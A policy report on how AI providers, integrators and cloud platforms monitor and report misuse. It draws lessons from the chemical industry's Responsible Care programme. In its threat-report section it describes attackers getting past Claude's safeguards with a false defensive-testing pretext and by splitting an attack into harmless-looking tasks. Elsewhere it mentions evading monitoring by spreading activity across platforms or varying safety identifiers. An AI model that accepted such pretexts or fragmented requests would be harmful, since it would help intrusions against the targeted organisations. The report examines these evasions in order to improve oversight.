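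Trained staff then read what the software flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour, because the user may be a novelist or someone upset by the news. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or decide that the user broke the rules. OpenAI may then suspend or ban the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Users can appeal.

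A small number of cases get a deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but only the company and the user know about most bans. OpenAI set this reporting threshold itself, and it is much higher than the one for EU sellers of explosives ingredients, who must report any transaction they have reasonable grounds to suspect.

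### Many users behind one key

Suppose a company sells a study assistant to 50,000 students, and one of them keeps asking how to make a virus more dangerous. All the students' requests reach the AI provider under the company's API key. If the provider cuts off the key, the other 49,999 students lose their assistant too.

OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

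A fair threshold for a whole organisation is hard to set. Every large integrator would eventually exceed a limit on the number of suspicious requests, while a limit on the share of requests that are suspicious would let one attacker hide among thousands of honest users.

OpenAI can tell an integrator's users apart by a safety identifier, a code that the integrator attaches to each request to show which user sent it. OpenAI recommends making the code by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a string that does not show the original. OpenAI can then group one user's requests, delay the answers while it runs more checks, and block only that user.

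The consequences depend on the subject. OpenAI's general safety checks currently focus on biology and chemistry, and OpenAI cannot unblock an identifier blocked under them. In cybersecurity, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a user after human review and warnings, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access.

That gives integrators a reason to send identifiers, but OpenAI only recommends them, and Anthropic also leaves the choice to the integrator. Integrators that pay the least attention to misuse may be the most likely to skip them.

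Identifiers also depend on the integrator's honesty, since a reseller that wants to protect its customers could invent a new one for every request. Even with an honest integrator, a blocked user may open another account, so OpenAI asks integrators to prevent this. If two integrators create their identifiers differently, the provider cannot tell that the same person uses both services.

Hashing an email address gives only limited privacy, because anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one and look for a match. A random code is safer. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* offers integrators either method. The service passes requests to several providers and forwards the identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, even if it switches a request from one provider to another, so an identifier can reach the supplier through an intermediary that cooperates.

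Anthropic lets a platform create a profile for each of its users, or for each company it resells access to. The platform can add details such as the customer's country and when the account opened, but Anthropic does not verify them, according to Anthropic's *List User Profiles*. The platform attaches the profile's code to requests and can send the customer a link to enrol in an Anthropic programme (Anthropic's *User Profiles*). Anthropic can then approve or reject that customer separately from the platform. This could eventually help developers who reach Claude through another company's product and cannot get either company to verify them.

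An integrator's product may also have capabilities that the provider never tested. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "systems gain" for the improvement that comes from adding tools and instructions to a model. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger to find a previously unknown software flaw. A provider that sees only the requests may not know what the integrator's software does with the answers. Goemans and colleagues therefore want oversight to cover the systems built on models, and the cloud companies that host them, as well as the models.

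The integrator is better placed to watch the finished product. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that integrators generally require users to log in and give them a way to report problems, with a person monitoring the reports. Requiring a credit card or ID reduces the risk further. Integrators can also use OpenAI's free moderation tool to screen text for unsafe content. This is all advice, so a small integrator may do very little of it.

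### When a cloud platform does the monitoring

Cloud platforms run their own monitoring. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds customers responsible for what their end users put into its Bedrock service, and may use automated tools to detect abuse (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*). Authorised Microsoft employees can read flagged text. The company emails customers when it confirms abuse and usually lets them explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

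Some customers can apply for modified monitoring, under which Microsoft's staff do not review their text. Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

The platform may hold information that the model's developer needs. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS required customers to agree to share data with the model provider before using certain models. According to Anthropic's current documentation, however, data retained on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform stays in the cloud provider's environment. An attacker with an account on each platform could split the work between them, and Anthropic might struggle to link the activity unless the platforms pass on their warnings.

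### Contracts under which the provider keeps no data

Monitoring over time requires someone to store the requests. OpenAI normally keeps API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers can instead get zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because they handle confidential information. In return, approved customers take responsibility for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's rules.

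The provider can still check each request as it arrives and decide whether to refuse it. OpenAI adds such checks in cybersecurity for these customers. But its existing zero-retention systems evaluate each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), so they can miss a pattern that appears only across several interactions.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, both on its own platform and on cloud platforms. Many customers in regulated industries found this difficult. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic announced its own system in September.

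| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers stay | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard API | With OpenAI, normally up to 30 days | OpenAI's software and staff |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Nowhere after the request | Software, one interaction at a time |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | Software, across interactions |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention (imposed on specific customers over severe risks) | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags them | OpenAI's software and staff |
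| Anthropic, most capable models | With Anthropic or the cloud platform, 30 days | Software, then a small group of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | Anthropic's software, then the customer's staff |

Even under a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its systems flag it, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The company also keeps the results from its safety classifiers. Even with a promise that no employee will read the text, software still has to decrypt a conversation to check it.

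Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the new system analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen login credentials. It sends warnings directly to the customer. That works well if a thief is using a bank's account, because the bank is the victim and wants to stop the thief.

The system works less well if the customer itself is misusing the AI. A dishonest company would learn that the software had detected its misuse. An integrator might have to act against users who pay it, much as opioid distributors had to report pharmacies whose business they wanted to keep. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible customers, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how well Anthropic chooses them. Anthropic also promised those customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready, which left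 a gap in the monitoring it had called necessary.

### What the providers' threat reports show

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse they have stopped. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including scammers, hackers and covert influence campaigns, according to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*. OpenAI began these reports in February 2024, so the average is about two networks a month.

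A user can do a lot of harm before a supplier bans them. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms.

In November Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude they worked for a security company doing defensive tests, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. The company noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days and banned accounts as it found them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Monitoring probably limited the damage but did not prevent the first break-ins.

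In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities, exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude. Campaigns this large leave more evidence than one person asking a few dangerous questions, so they are probably easier to find.

The reports cannot show how many cases the providers missed. A rise in the number of cases is as hard to interpret as the rise in reports about explosives ingredients. Providers also choose which cases to publish. They certainly missed some, since outside researchers found thousands of relay servers passing requests to American providers.

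Two independent detection methods would allow a rough estimate of how many malicious accounts go undetected. If, for example, one method finds 40 malicious accounts, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the second method has found 30 per cent of the first method's accounts. If it finds the same share of all malicious accounts, there are about 100 in total. The two methods together have found 58, so about 42 remain undetected. The true number would be higher if both methods tend to catch the same careless people. Providers could also pay outside testers to imitate attackers, and publish how many of them were caught.

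### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, according to DW. About 25 other people were injured (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI did not contact the police.

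CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly confirmed its staff had considered a referral. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the law firm Edelson, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account, that some wanted to contact the police, and that company leaders decided against it.

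After she was banned, she returned to ChatGPT with a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

O'Leary wrote in a letter dated 26 February that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered that account today. The company now consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, and no longer expects a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack before considering a referral.

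These changes seem to have begun before the shooting, since O'Leary wrote that the work with experts had started several months earlier. OpenAI could then have reviewed the accounts it had already banned for violence under its old criteria, but the letter does not mention such a review.

After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI also promised a direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

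Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police might have found nothing to act on, but they could have compared the conversations with information OpenAI did not have. With the ban, OpenAI used what it knew only to protect its own service.

This is also only one of the cases in which OpenAI banned a user without a referral. Judging the old threshold fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned and how many of those users went on to hurt someone, but O'Leary's letter includes neither number.

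### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is rare, so even a very accurate detector mostly flags honest people. In an illustrative example, a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 95 per cent of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest ones. The provider then uses the same detector on 20,000 vetted accounts, 20 of them malicious.

| | All accounts | Vetted accounts |
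|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Malicious accounts | 100 | 20 |
| Malicious accounts flagged | 95 | 19 |
| Honest accounts flagged | About 10,000 | About 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 49% |
| Review time, at 30 minutes per flag | About 5,000 hours | About 20 hours |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but its flags are more often correct in the second because malicious accounts are 100 times as common there. They could be that common if attackers concentrate on a restricted model.

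Better vetting would make a larger share of the flags wrong. If it kept out 18 of the 20 malicious accounts, the detector would probably flag the other two along with about 20 honest customers. But there would be much less misuse to find, and a reviewer could check all the flagged accounts in a day or two.

So vetting helps monitoring mainly by making the group small enough to watch closely. The provider could even use a more sensitive detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest accounts, since this would produce about 200 false flags among vetted customers, compared with 100,000 among all accounts.

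Reviewers also know more about a vetted customer. If a company's application said it would analyse malware, reviewers can expect questions about malware but not about viruses that infect people. They can only make this comparison if they can see the application when they review a flag.

The provider still has to watch the other accounts, which in this example include more attackers in total. A second check of the flagged accounts can help. If it catches 95 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the honest ones, about 90 malicious and 100 honest accounts remain flagged. But this assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. A second classifier that reads the same text may wrongly flag the same crime novel, so the second check should use other evidence, such as payment details or links to banned accounts.

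Integrators make these calculations less reliable, because one account may represent a million people. A provider that counts the integrator as a single customer will underestimate both the number of possible attackers and the number of honest people it might cut off. With an identifier for each user, the provider could apply the detector to individual users, though it still could not vet them itself.

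### Privacy and over-reporting

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal problems and worst thoughts. If they know that an employee might read the conversation and call the police, some may stop asking for help. Providers reply that software does most of the checking and that few people can read the text. Anthropic, for example, records every access to the retained data for its most capable models in a log that reviewers cannot alter. These safeguards protect users from curious employees but do little for someone who is afraid of the police. A narrow, published rule for when providers contact the police would help more, because users could see that describing a violent thought is not enough.

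The second objection is that companies will report too much. If the provider in the example sent every flag to the police, officers would have to investigate about 10,000 innocent people to find 95 dangerous ones. A police visit could also make things worse for someone in a mental health crisis. After Tumbler Ridge, companies have more reason to over-report, since a missed attack is much more likely to become international news than an unnecessary police visit.

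Human review before any referral partly addresses this objection. Providers can also take less drastic steps, such as directing a distressed user to a local helpline.

Monitoring also flags professionals whose work resembles misuse. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may sometimes flag legitimate research. AWS cites police analysts who review threats and health workers who process notes about people in crisis. In the OpenAI forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer complained that neither a warning nor the reply to an appeal identified the prompt or rule involved. A very precise explanation could show an attacker what to avoid, but a provider could at least name the rule and the general type of request.

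### What a shared reporting body would need

A shared body could combine reports about the same user from several AI companies, much as the opioid clearinghouse combines distributors' data. It would also need to accept reports from integrators and cloud platforms, because they may know who the user is when the AI company does not.

The law would have to define what companies must report and protect those that report in good faith. A list limited to planned violence, biological weapons and serious cyberattacks would be easier to defend than a duty to report anything suspicious. The body receiving the reports would also need a way to recognize the same person across companies. Current safety identifiers are not designed for this, so in serious cases the body would need the legal power to ask an integrator for the user's identity.

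The volume of reports could be the hardest practical problem. US law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, which received more than 20 million reports in 2024. Software can recognise many of those images because someone has reported them before. A person usually has to judge a conversation about violence, so an AI reporting body would have to accept far fewer reports and require someone at the company to review each one first.

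The body that receives companies' reports should tell them which ones were useful and publish how many led to an investigation. It should also delete unfounded reports after a fixed period and give people a way to challenge false ones. An independent auditor could check a sample of the cases that companies decided not to report, to see whether their threshold for reporting was too high.

Reports would sometimes need to cross borders. In 2025, for example, Canadian police needed information held by OpenAI, an American company. But a body that sent reports to every country's police would also send them to governments that treat criticism as terrorism. The body would have to decide in advance which authorities could receive reports, and for which crimes.

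## What Responsible Care achieved, with and without audits

An outside auditor can check whether a company follows a voluntary code, but measuring the code's effect requires a comparison with companies that never joined. Responsible Care is one of the few voluntary codes that researchers can test this way, because since 1987 American chemical plants above a modest size have had to report their toxic emissions to the EPA, whether or not their owners belong to the trade association. Researchers can also compare the programme with and without audits, because members assessed themselves through the 1990s but from 2005 needed outside certification.

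### Pollution while members assessed themselves

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, about a third of which belonged to members. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropanol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below what they estimated was normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

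Companies with dirtier plants than their competitors were more likely to join Responsible Care. In one model, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after the programme began than before, but members did not.

A second model compared each company or plant with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between members and others. In this model, membership had no significant effect. However, the estimate depends only on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not helped.

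Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies chose whether to join, a problem called self-selection. If struggling companies joined to get advice, members would look worse than non-members even if the advice was useful. The programme would also look effective without having changed anything if companies that were already cleaning up joined to get the credit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the reasons companies join by using instruments. An instrument is something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. In their example, local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Membership covers all of Dow's plants, so a plant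 in Louisiana is included for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. If such plants then pollute less than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join, the programme probably reduced their pollution.

They found no such improvement. They used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated, in the final version of their study published in 2013, that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel between three and four years of progress.

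The instruments are valid only if events at Dow's New Jersey plant affect pollution at its Louisiana plant only through its membership in the programme. If Dow used a cleaner process from one plant at the other, the programme would look better than it was, so this cannot explain the bad result. If Dow moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, that could explain at least part of it. An earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, found no average change in pollution relative to plant size, and only some versions of its analysis showed an increase in air pollution, of 7 to 9 per cent. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but none of these results suggests that membership made the average plant cleaner.

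### Accidents

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members had more of these accidents per plant than non-members, but their plants may already have been more dangerous before they joined. The instrument this time was the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants, which federal rules were forcing it to reduce. A company with a large share could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. The equipment it had to install burns or absorbs fumes before they leave the plant, and should do little to prevent falls or explosions.

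The table gives accidents per 100 plants a year, from the slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

| | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members, estimated without the programme | Members, estimated with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Those involving process safety or matters in the codes | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
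| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

On these estimates, membership prevented 2.99 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. That is probably too large, because the model predicts that without the programme there would have been more accidents of the kind in the second row than serious accidents in total, even though the former are a subset of the latter. The first two results are also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and the result for fatal accidents is not significant even at that level.

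Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members' plants with similar non-member plants and found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences between plants, but the smaller figure is easier to believe. Even that reduction would be worthwhile, since they estimate that it saved $180 million a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the programme reduced accidents but not pollution because the costs and benefits differ. A company that prevents an explosion saves on liability and insurance, and its workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Much of the improvement can come from managers' attention, which the programme encouraged by making chief executives sign annual reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the company may get little in return for reducing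 emissions that the law does not restrict.

Refusing a suspicious customer is more like cutting pollution than preventing accidents, because the supplier loses a sale and most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The accident results are therefore weak evidence that a voluntary code would produce strict customer vetting.

### What outside certification added

Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it was taking Lenox's critical research seriously and had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system. In 2003 the association gave members two years to obtain certification and threatened to remove any that failed, according to von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study on lessons for AI standards.

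Two studies tested whether third-party certification helped. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They measured how members' accident record changed after certification became compulsory, then subtracted the change among non-members over the same years, which should remove the effect of new laws or technology that affected both groups. They found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied emissions from 821 plants over the same period, using instrumental variables to account for companies choosing whether to join. They found no detectable effect on emissions.

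These results do not prove that the audits were useless. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Certification was also a smaller change than it sounds, because about half the members had already had a voluntary review by mid-2000, according to Nash. Von Knebel reports that legal requirements covered about 13 per cent of the programme's content in the early years and about 75 per cent by 2000, so certification had less to add.

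The design of the audits may also have limited their effect. Members chose their own auditors, and a company with more than 40 sites only had to have eight inspected. An auditor who certifies a management system mainly confirms that the company has procedures and follows them, so the company can pass even if its emissions stay the same.

The American Chemistry Council's own figures are more encouraging. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24 per cent fall since 2017 in the most serious category of process safety events. But these figures cover only members. Members' emissions were also falling in the 1990s, and the programme looked ineffective only when King and Lenox compared them with non-members' emissions.

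### Did members look after their products?

All of these studies measure what happened at members' own plants, not what customers did with the chemicals, so a company could have had perfect scores for pollution and accidents while selling to anyone who asked. The first study's toxicity weights, for example, count isopropanol as almost harmless. That is reasonable for a leak, but isopropanol can also be used to make sarin, and Belgian firms shipped it to Syria.

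The evidence on stewardship itself consists mostly of interviews. In *Industry codes as agents of change*, Howard, Nash and Ehrenfeld (1999) examined how 16 American companies put Responsible Care into practice. The companies adopted similar practices where their public image was at stake, but their practices varied elsewhere.

According to Nash, the researchers sorted the companies into four groups. "Drifters" said the programme had little effect beyond making them write down what they already did. "Promoters" used it mainly to advertise a good reputation. "Adopters" found it useful and involved product managers, designers and marketing staff. "Leaders" committed substantial money and senior managers' time. Customers and neighbours could therefore tell very little from membership alone about which sort of company they were dealing with.

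Nearly all the companies had become more involved with their local communities, and many interviewees thought this was the whole purpose of Responsible Care. All 16 companies audited the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals. A handful also dropped distributors, but Nash mentions no company that cut off a customer. Some may have done so quietly, but if it had been common, an example would probably have come up in the interviews, since ending sales was the strongest step in the product stewardship code.

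This difference makes commercial sense. A manufacturer pays a carrier and can hire another, while a customer pays the manufacturer. Distributors fall in between because they buy the product but also depend on the manufacturer for supply.

Other evidence is thin. Fleischer and Troege (2004), in *Organising Product Stewardship in Large Chemical Companies*, interviewed two large makers of speciality chemicals, but the interviews were about how the companies organised the work. In the voluntary reviews of the 1990s, reviewers asked companies how they tracked their customers' performance and discussed it with those customers, but each company owned the resulting report and decided who could read it.

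The certification studies cannot fill this gap because their data end in 2010, and independent audits of members' progress on the newer Product Safety Code began only in 2017, according to Chemical Week (2017). Whether outside audits improve care for downstream use is therefore still unknown. Nash suggested studying a closely related question by comparing distributors that handle members' products with distributors that do not. Researchers could apply the same method to AI by sending identical test requests to the products of integrators whose providers impose strict conditions and of those whose providers do not.

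### Why the association rarely punished anyone

Until the reforms of the early 2000s, members graded themselves once a year on a six-point scale, from taking no action to reassessing practices already in place. At first, only the consultant who added up the results knew how each company had scored. In 1996 the association set its first deadline, giving members until the end of 1999 to put every practice into effect.

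The codes also set no performance targets. A member had to make "ongoing" reductions in waste, but King and Lenox note that it could do this by using less paper in its offices or by redesigning its production. A company that only used less paper could honestly report progress, and a board that wanted to punish it would have had trouble identifying a rule it had broken.

The association put some pressure on members that lagged behind. In 1996 its board agreed to give their names to a committee, which contacted them. In MIT News' *Paper focuses on chemicals' image*, an association official described 32 members that seemed to be struggling in 1997. The association offered them help, a few left, and the official saw "monumental changes" in others. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000 the association had expelled nobody, although its stated policy was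 to remove companies that persistently ignored the programme.

Weak enforcement may have made membership more attractive to careless companies. King and Lenox argue that a common code can hide carelessness, because outsiders can't easily tell careless members from careful ones. After an accident, a careless member could also cite the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Both advantages matter more to companies with poor records, which fits the finding that dirtier companies joined more often.

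Antitrust law was one reason Responsible Care's enforcement was gentle. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a joint decision to punish a rival can look like such an agreement. In 1961 the US Supreme Court let a manufacturer sue a gas association over its seal of approval, because gas companies allegedly refused to supply gas for burners that lacked the seal. Even a good safety argument is not always a defence. In 1978 the court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

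But antitrust law only partly explains the manufacturers' association's reluctance to expel members. The chemical distributors' association, subject to the same law, ended 12 memberships in the 1990s because members refused outside checks. The manufacturers' association also threatened removal in 2003. Expelling a company carries less legal risk if it can keep trading without its membership, as most chemical companies can. Trade associations also depend on members' fees, which Nash argues makes them reluctant to demand much. A company that felt harassed could leave and still benefit from much of the association's lobbying.

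### Nuclear power and the value of being watched

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute dealt with fewer companies than the chemical association did, and regulation limited economic competition between the nuclear companies.

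The institute also had the backing of a powerful regulator. It twice passed its own critical assessment of a company to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute did not have to punish companies itself because it could report its findings to a regulator that could punish them.

The evidence that the nuclear industry's program succeeded is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every company in an industry joins a program at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. Nuclear safety may have improved for other reasons, such as stricter regulation after the accident.

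Research on a wider range of industries also suggests that outside scrutiny matters. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Those that had committed to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, or if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

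The same researchers had earlier studied an EPA programme that reduces penalties for companies that monitor themselves and report their own violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) found fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution among participating facilities, but the evidence was strong only for those with clean records. They explain that a promise identifies good companies only if it is too burdensome for bad ones to imitate. Signing a code takes little effort, whereas reporting a violation draws a regulator's attention.

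In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Short suggests that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs" in addition to regulators. But they need information to do this, and Responsible Care gave outsiders very little until it began to publish members' performance.

### Shared commitments and audits in AI

In May 2024, 16 AI companies made similar promises at a summit in Seoul. They committed to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company sets its own thresholds, much as each chemical company chose how much waste to cut, so a company with low standards can easily keep its promise.

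Later rules gave outsiders a role in checking or enforcing some of these promises. California's SB 53 lets the state seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. This makes vague commitments riskier to ignore but also gives companies a reason to make them vaguer. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice generally requires independent outside evaluators to test the most capable models, with exceptions such as models about as safe as one already assessed. If a provider falls short, the AI Office can act under the AI Act itself, so it could play the role the nuclear regulator played for the nuclear industry's institute.

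The chemical industry's results also suggest that auditors should test whether an AI provider's safeguards work. An audit that only confirms the provider has a policy on vetting customers will resemble the certification that had no detectable effect. Auditors could instead apply for access as a shell company, resell some of that access and send suspicious requests, then record how long the provider took to notice. Someone other than the provider should choose the auditor, and the main results should be public.

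AI companies that haven't joined a code should have to publish the same figures as those that have. Researchers could not have discovered that Responsible Care had failed to cut pollution if the law had not made every large plant report. If only companies that join a code publish failure rates, they may look worse than those that don't, and nobody will be able to tell whether the code works.

### Can AI companies agree on safety rules?

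On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Rivals can make similar public statements without having agreed on anything, so the plaintiffs will need to show that there was an agreement.

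Even a weak antitrust case may discourage companies from cooperating, because their lawyers have to consider the cost of defending it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

Both positions are reasonable, since they may apply to different kinds of cooperation. Companies can usually share a method for testing models, or warn each other about a new jailbreak, without limiting competition. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier because it restricts what customers can buy. A joint blacklist of integrators is also risky. One provider can generally refuse a customer on its own, but if the leading providers agree to refuse the same customer, that customer may have no comparable supplier left and could sue them for a boycott. It would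 be safer for the providers to share evidence of misuse and decide separately.

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance seems better suited to product stewardship duties. A broad exemption could let the largest providers set conditions that suit themselves and exclude smaller rivals, while guidance could confirm that providers may share incident reports, use common tests and require independent audits. It could also explain how an association may expel a member that fails an audit, which the chemical manufacturers had still not done after more than a decade of Responsible Care.

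## How industry influence and weak design emptied some schemes

A stewardship scheme can fail through capture, where the companies it covers shape the rules or their enforcement for their own benefit. It can also be hollow, where companies meet their duties on paper while the harm continues. Stricter rules can repair a hollow scheme, but they won't last if the companies can get them weakened.

Proving capture requires evidence that companies changed a rule or its enforcement and gained at the public's expense. Lobbying alone is not enough, because companies often fail to get what they ask for and sometimes ask for good rules. It is easier to show that a duty is hollow, because that only requires evidence that companies comply without achieving the duty's purpose.

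### Was Responsible Care meant to prevent regulation?

For *Motivation of chemical industry social responsibility through Responsible Care*, Givel (2007) studied internal industry documents. He concluded that Responsible Care's main goal was to change public opinion and oppose stricter health and environmental laws, according to a summary in *Bibliometric Analysis of Corporate Social Responsibility and Its Impact on Community Health*.

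The chemical industry did little to hide that it wanted to avoid regulation. Partridge, in *Corporate Self-Regulation*, recalls its leaders saying that if they didn't clean up their act, the government would. But this motive does not prove capture, because a company that cleans up to avoid a law may still do what the law would have required.

Other research on internal documents has a similar limit. In *Unveiling chemical industry secrets*, Dong and Gagnon (2025) reviewed 18 papers that used such documents and found attempted or successful regulatory capture in 15. They included only papers that examined some kind of corporate capture, and most of the documents came from lawsuits, which tend to involve the worst conduct. The review shows how companies tried to influence regulators, but not how often they succeeded.

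The "audit privilege" laws of the 1990s are stronger evidence. Responsible Care committed its members to report their performance publicly. Meanwhile, according to PBS's *Trade Secrets*, large chemical manufacturers promoted laws that let companies keep secret any pollution problems they found in their own audits. At least 25 states adopted such laws. Companies had to report violations to the state and promise to correct them, but in many states they escaped most penalties and could withhold nearly all the details, even from regulators.

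Supporters said companies would look harder for problems if they did not fear punishment. A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that the laws did not change how many companies disclosed and corrected violations. This nearly meets the test for capture, since the manufacturers helped change the law and gained secrecy, while the promised public benefit did not appear.

The chemical industry sometimes failed to block disclosure rules. *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante, 1998) reports that the Chemical Manufacturers Association sued to keep 152 chemicals off the federal list of emissions that plants must report. The EPA still roughly doubled the list, to about 600. This was an important defeat. According to PBS, a Dow executive had said that mandatory disclosure did more than all other legislation combined to make companies cut emissions voluntarily.

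### How the programme protected competitors

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King tested whether Responsible Care reduced the harm that one company's accident did to others. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. For each company, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the market, then measured how far the price departed from that pattern over the five days after another company's accident.

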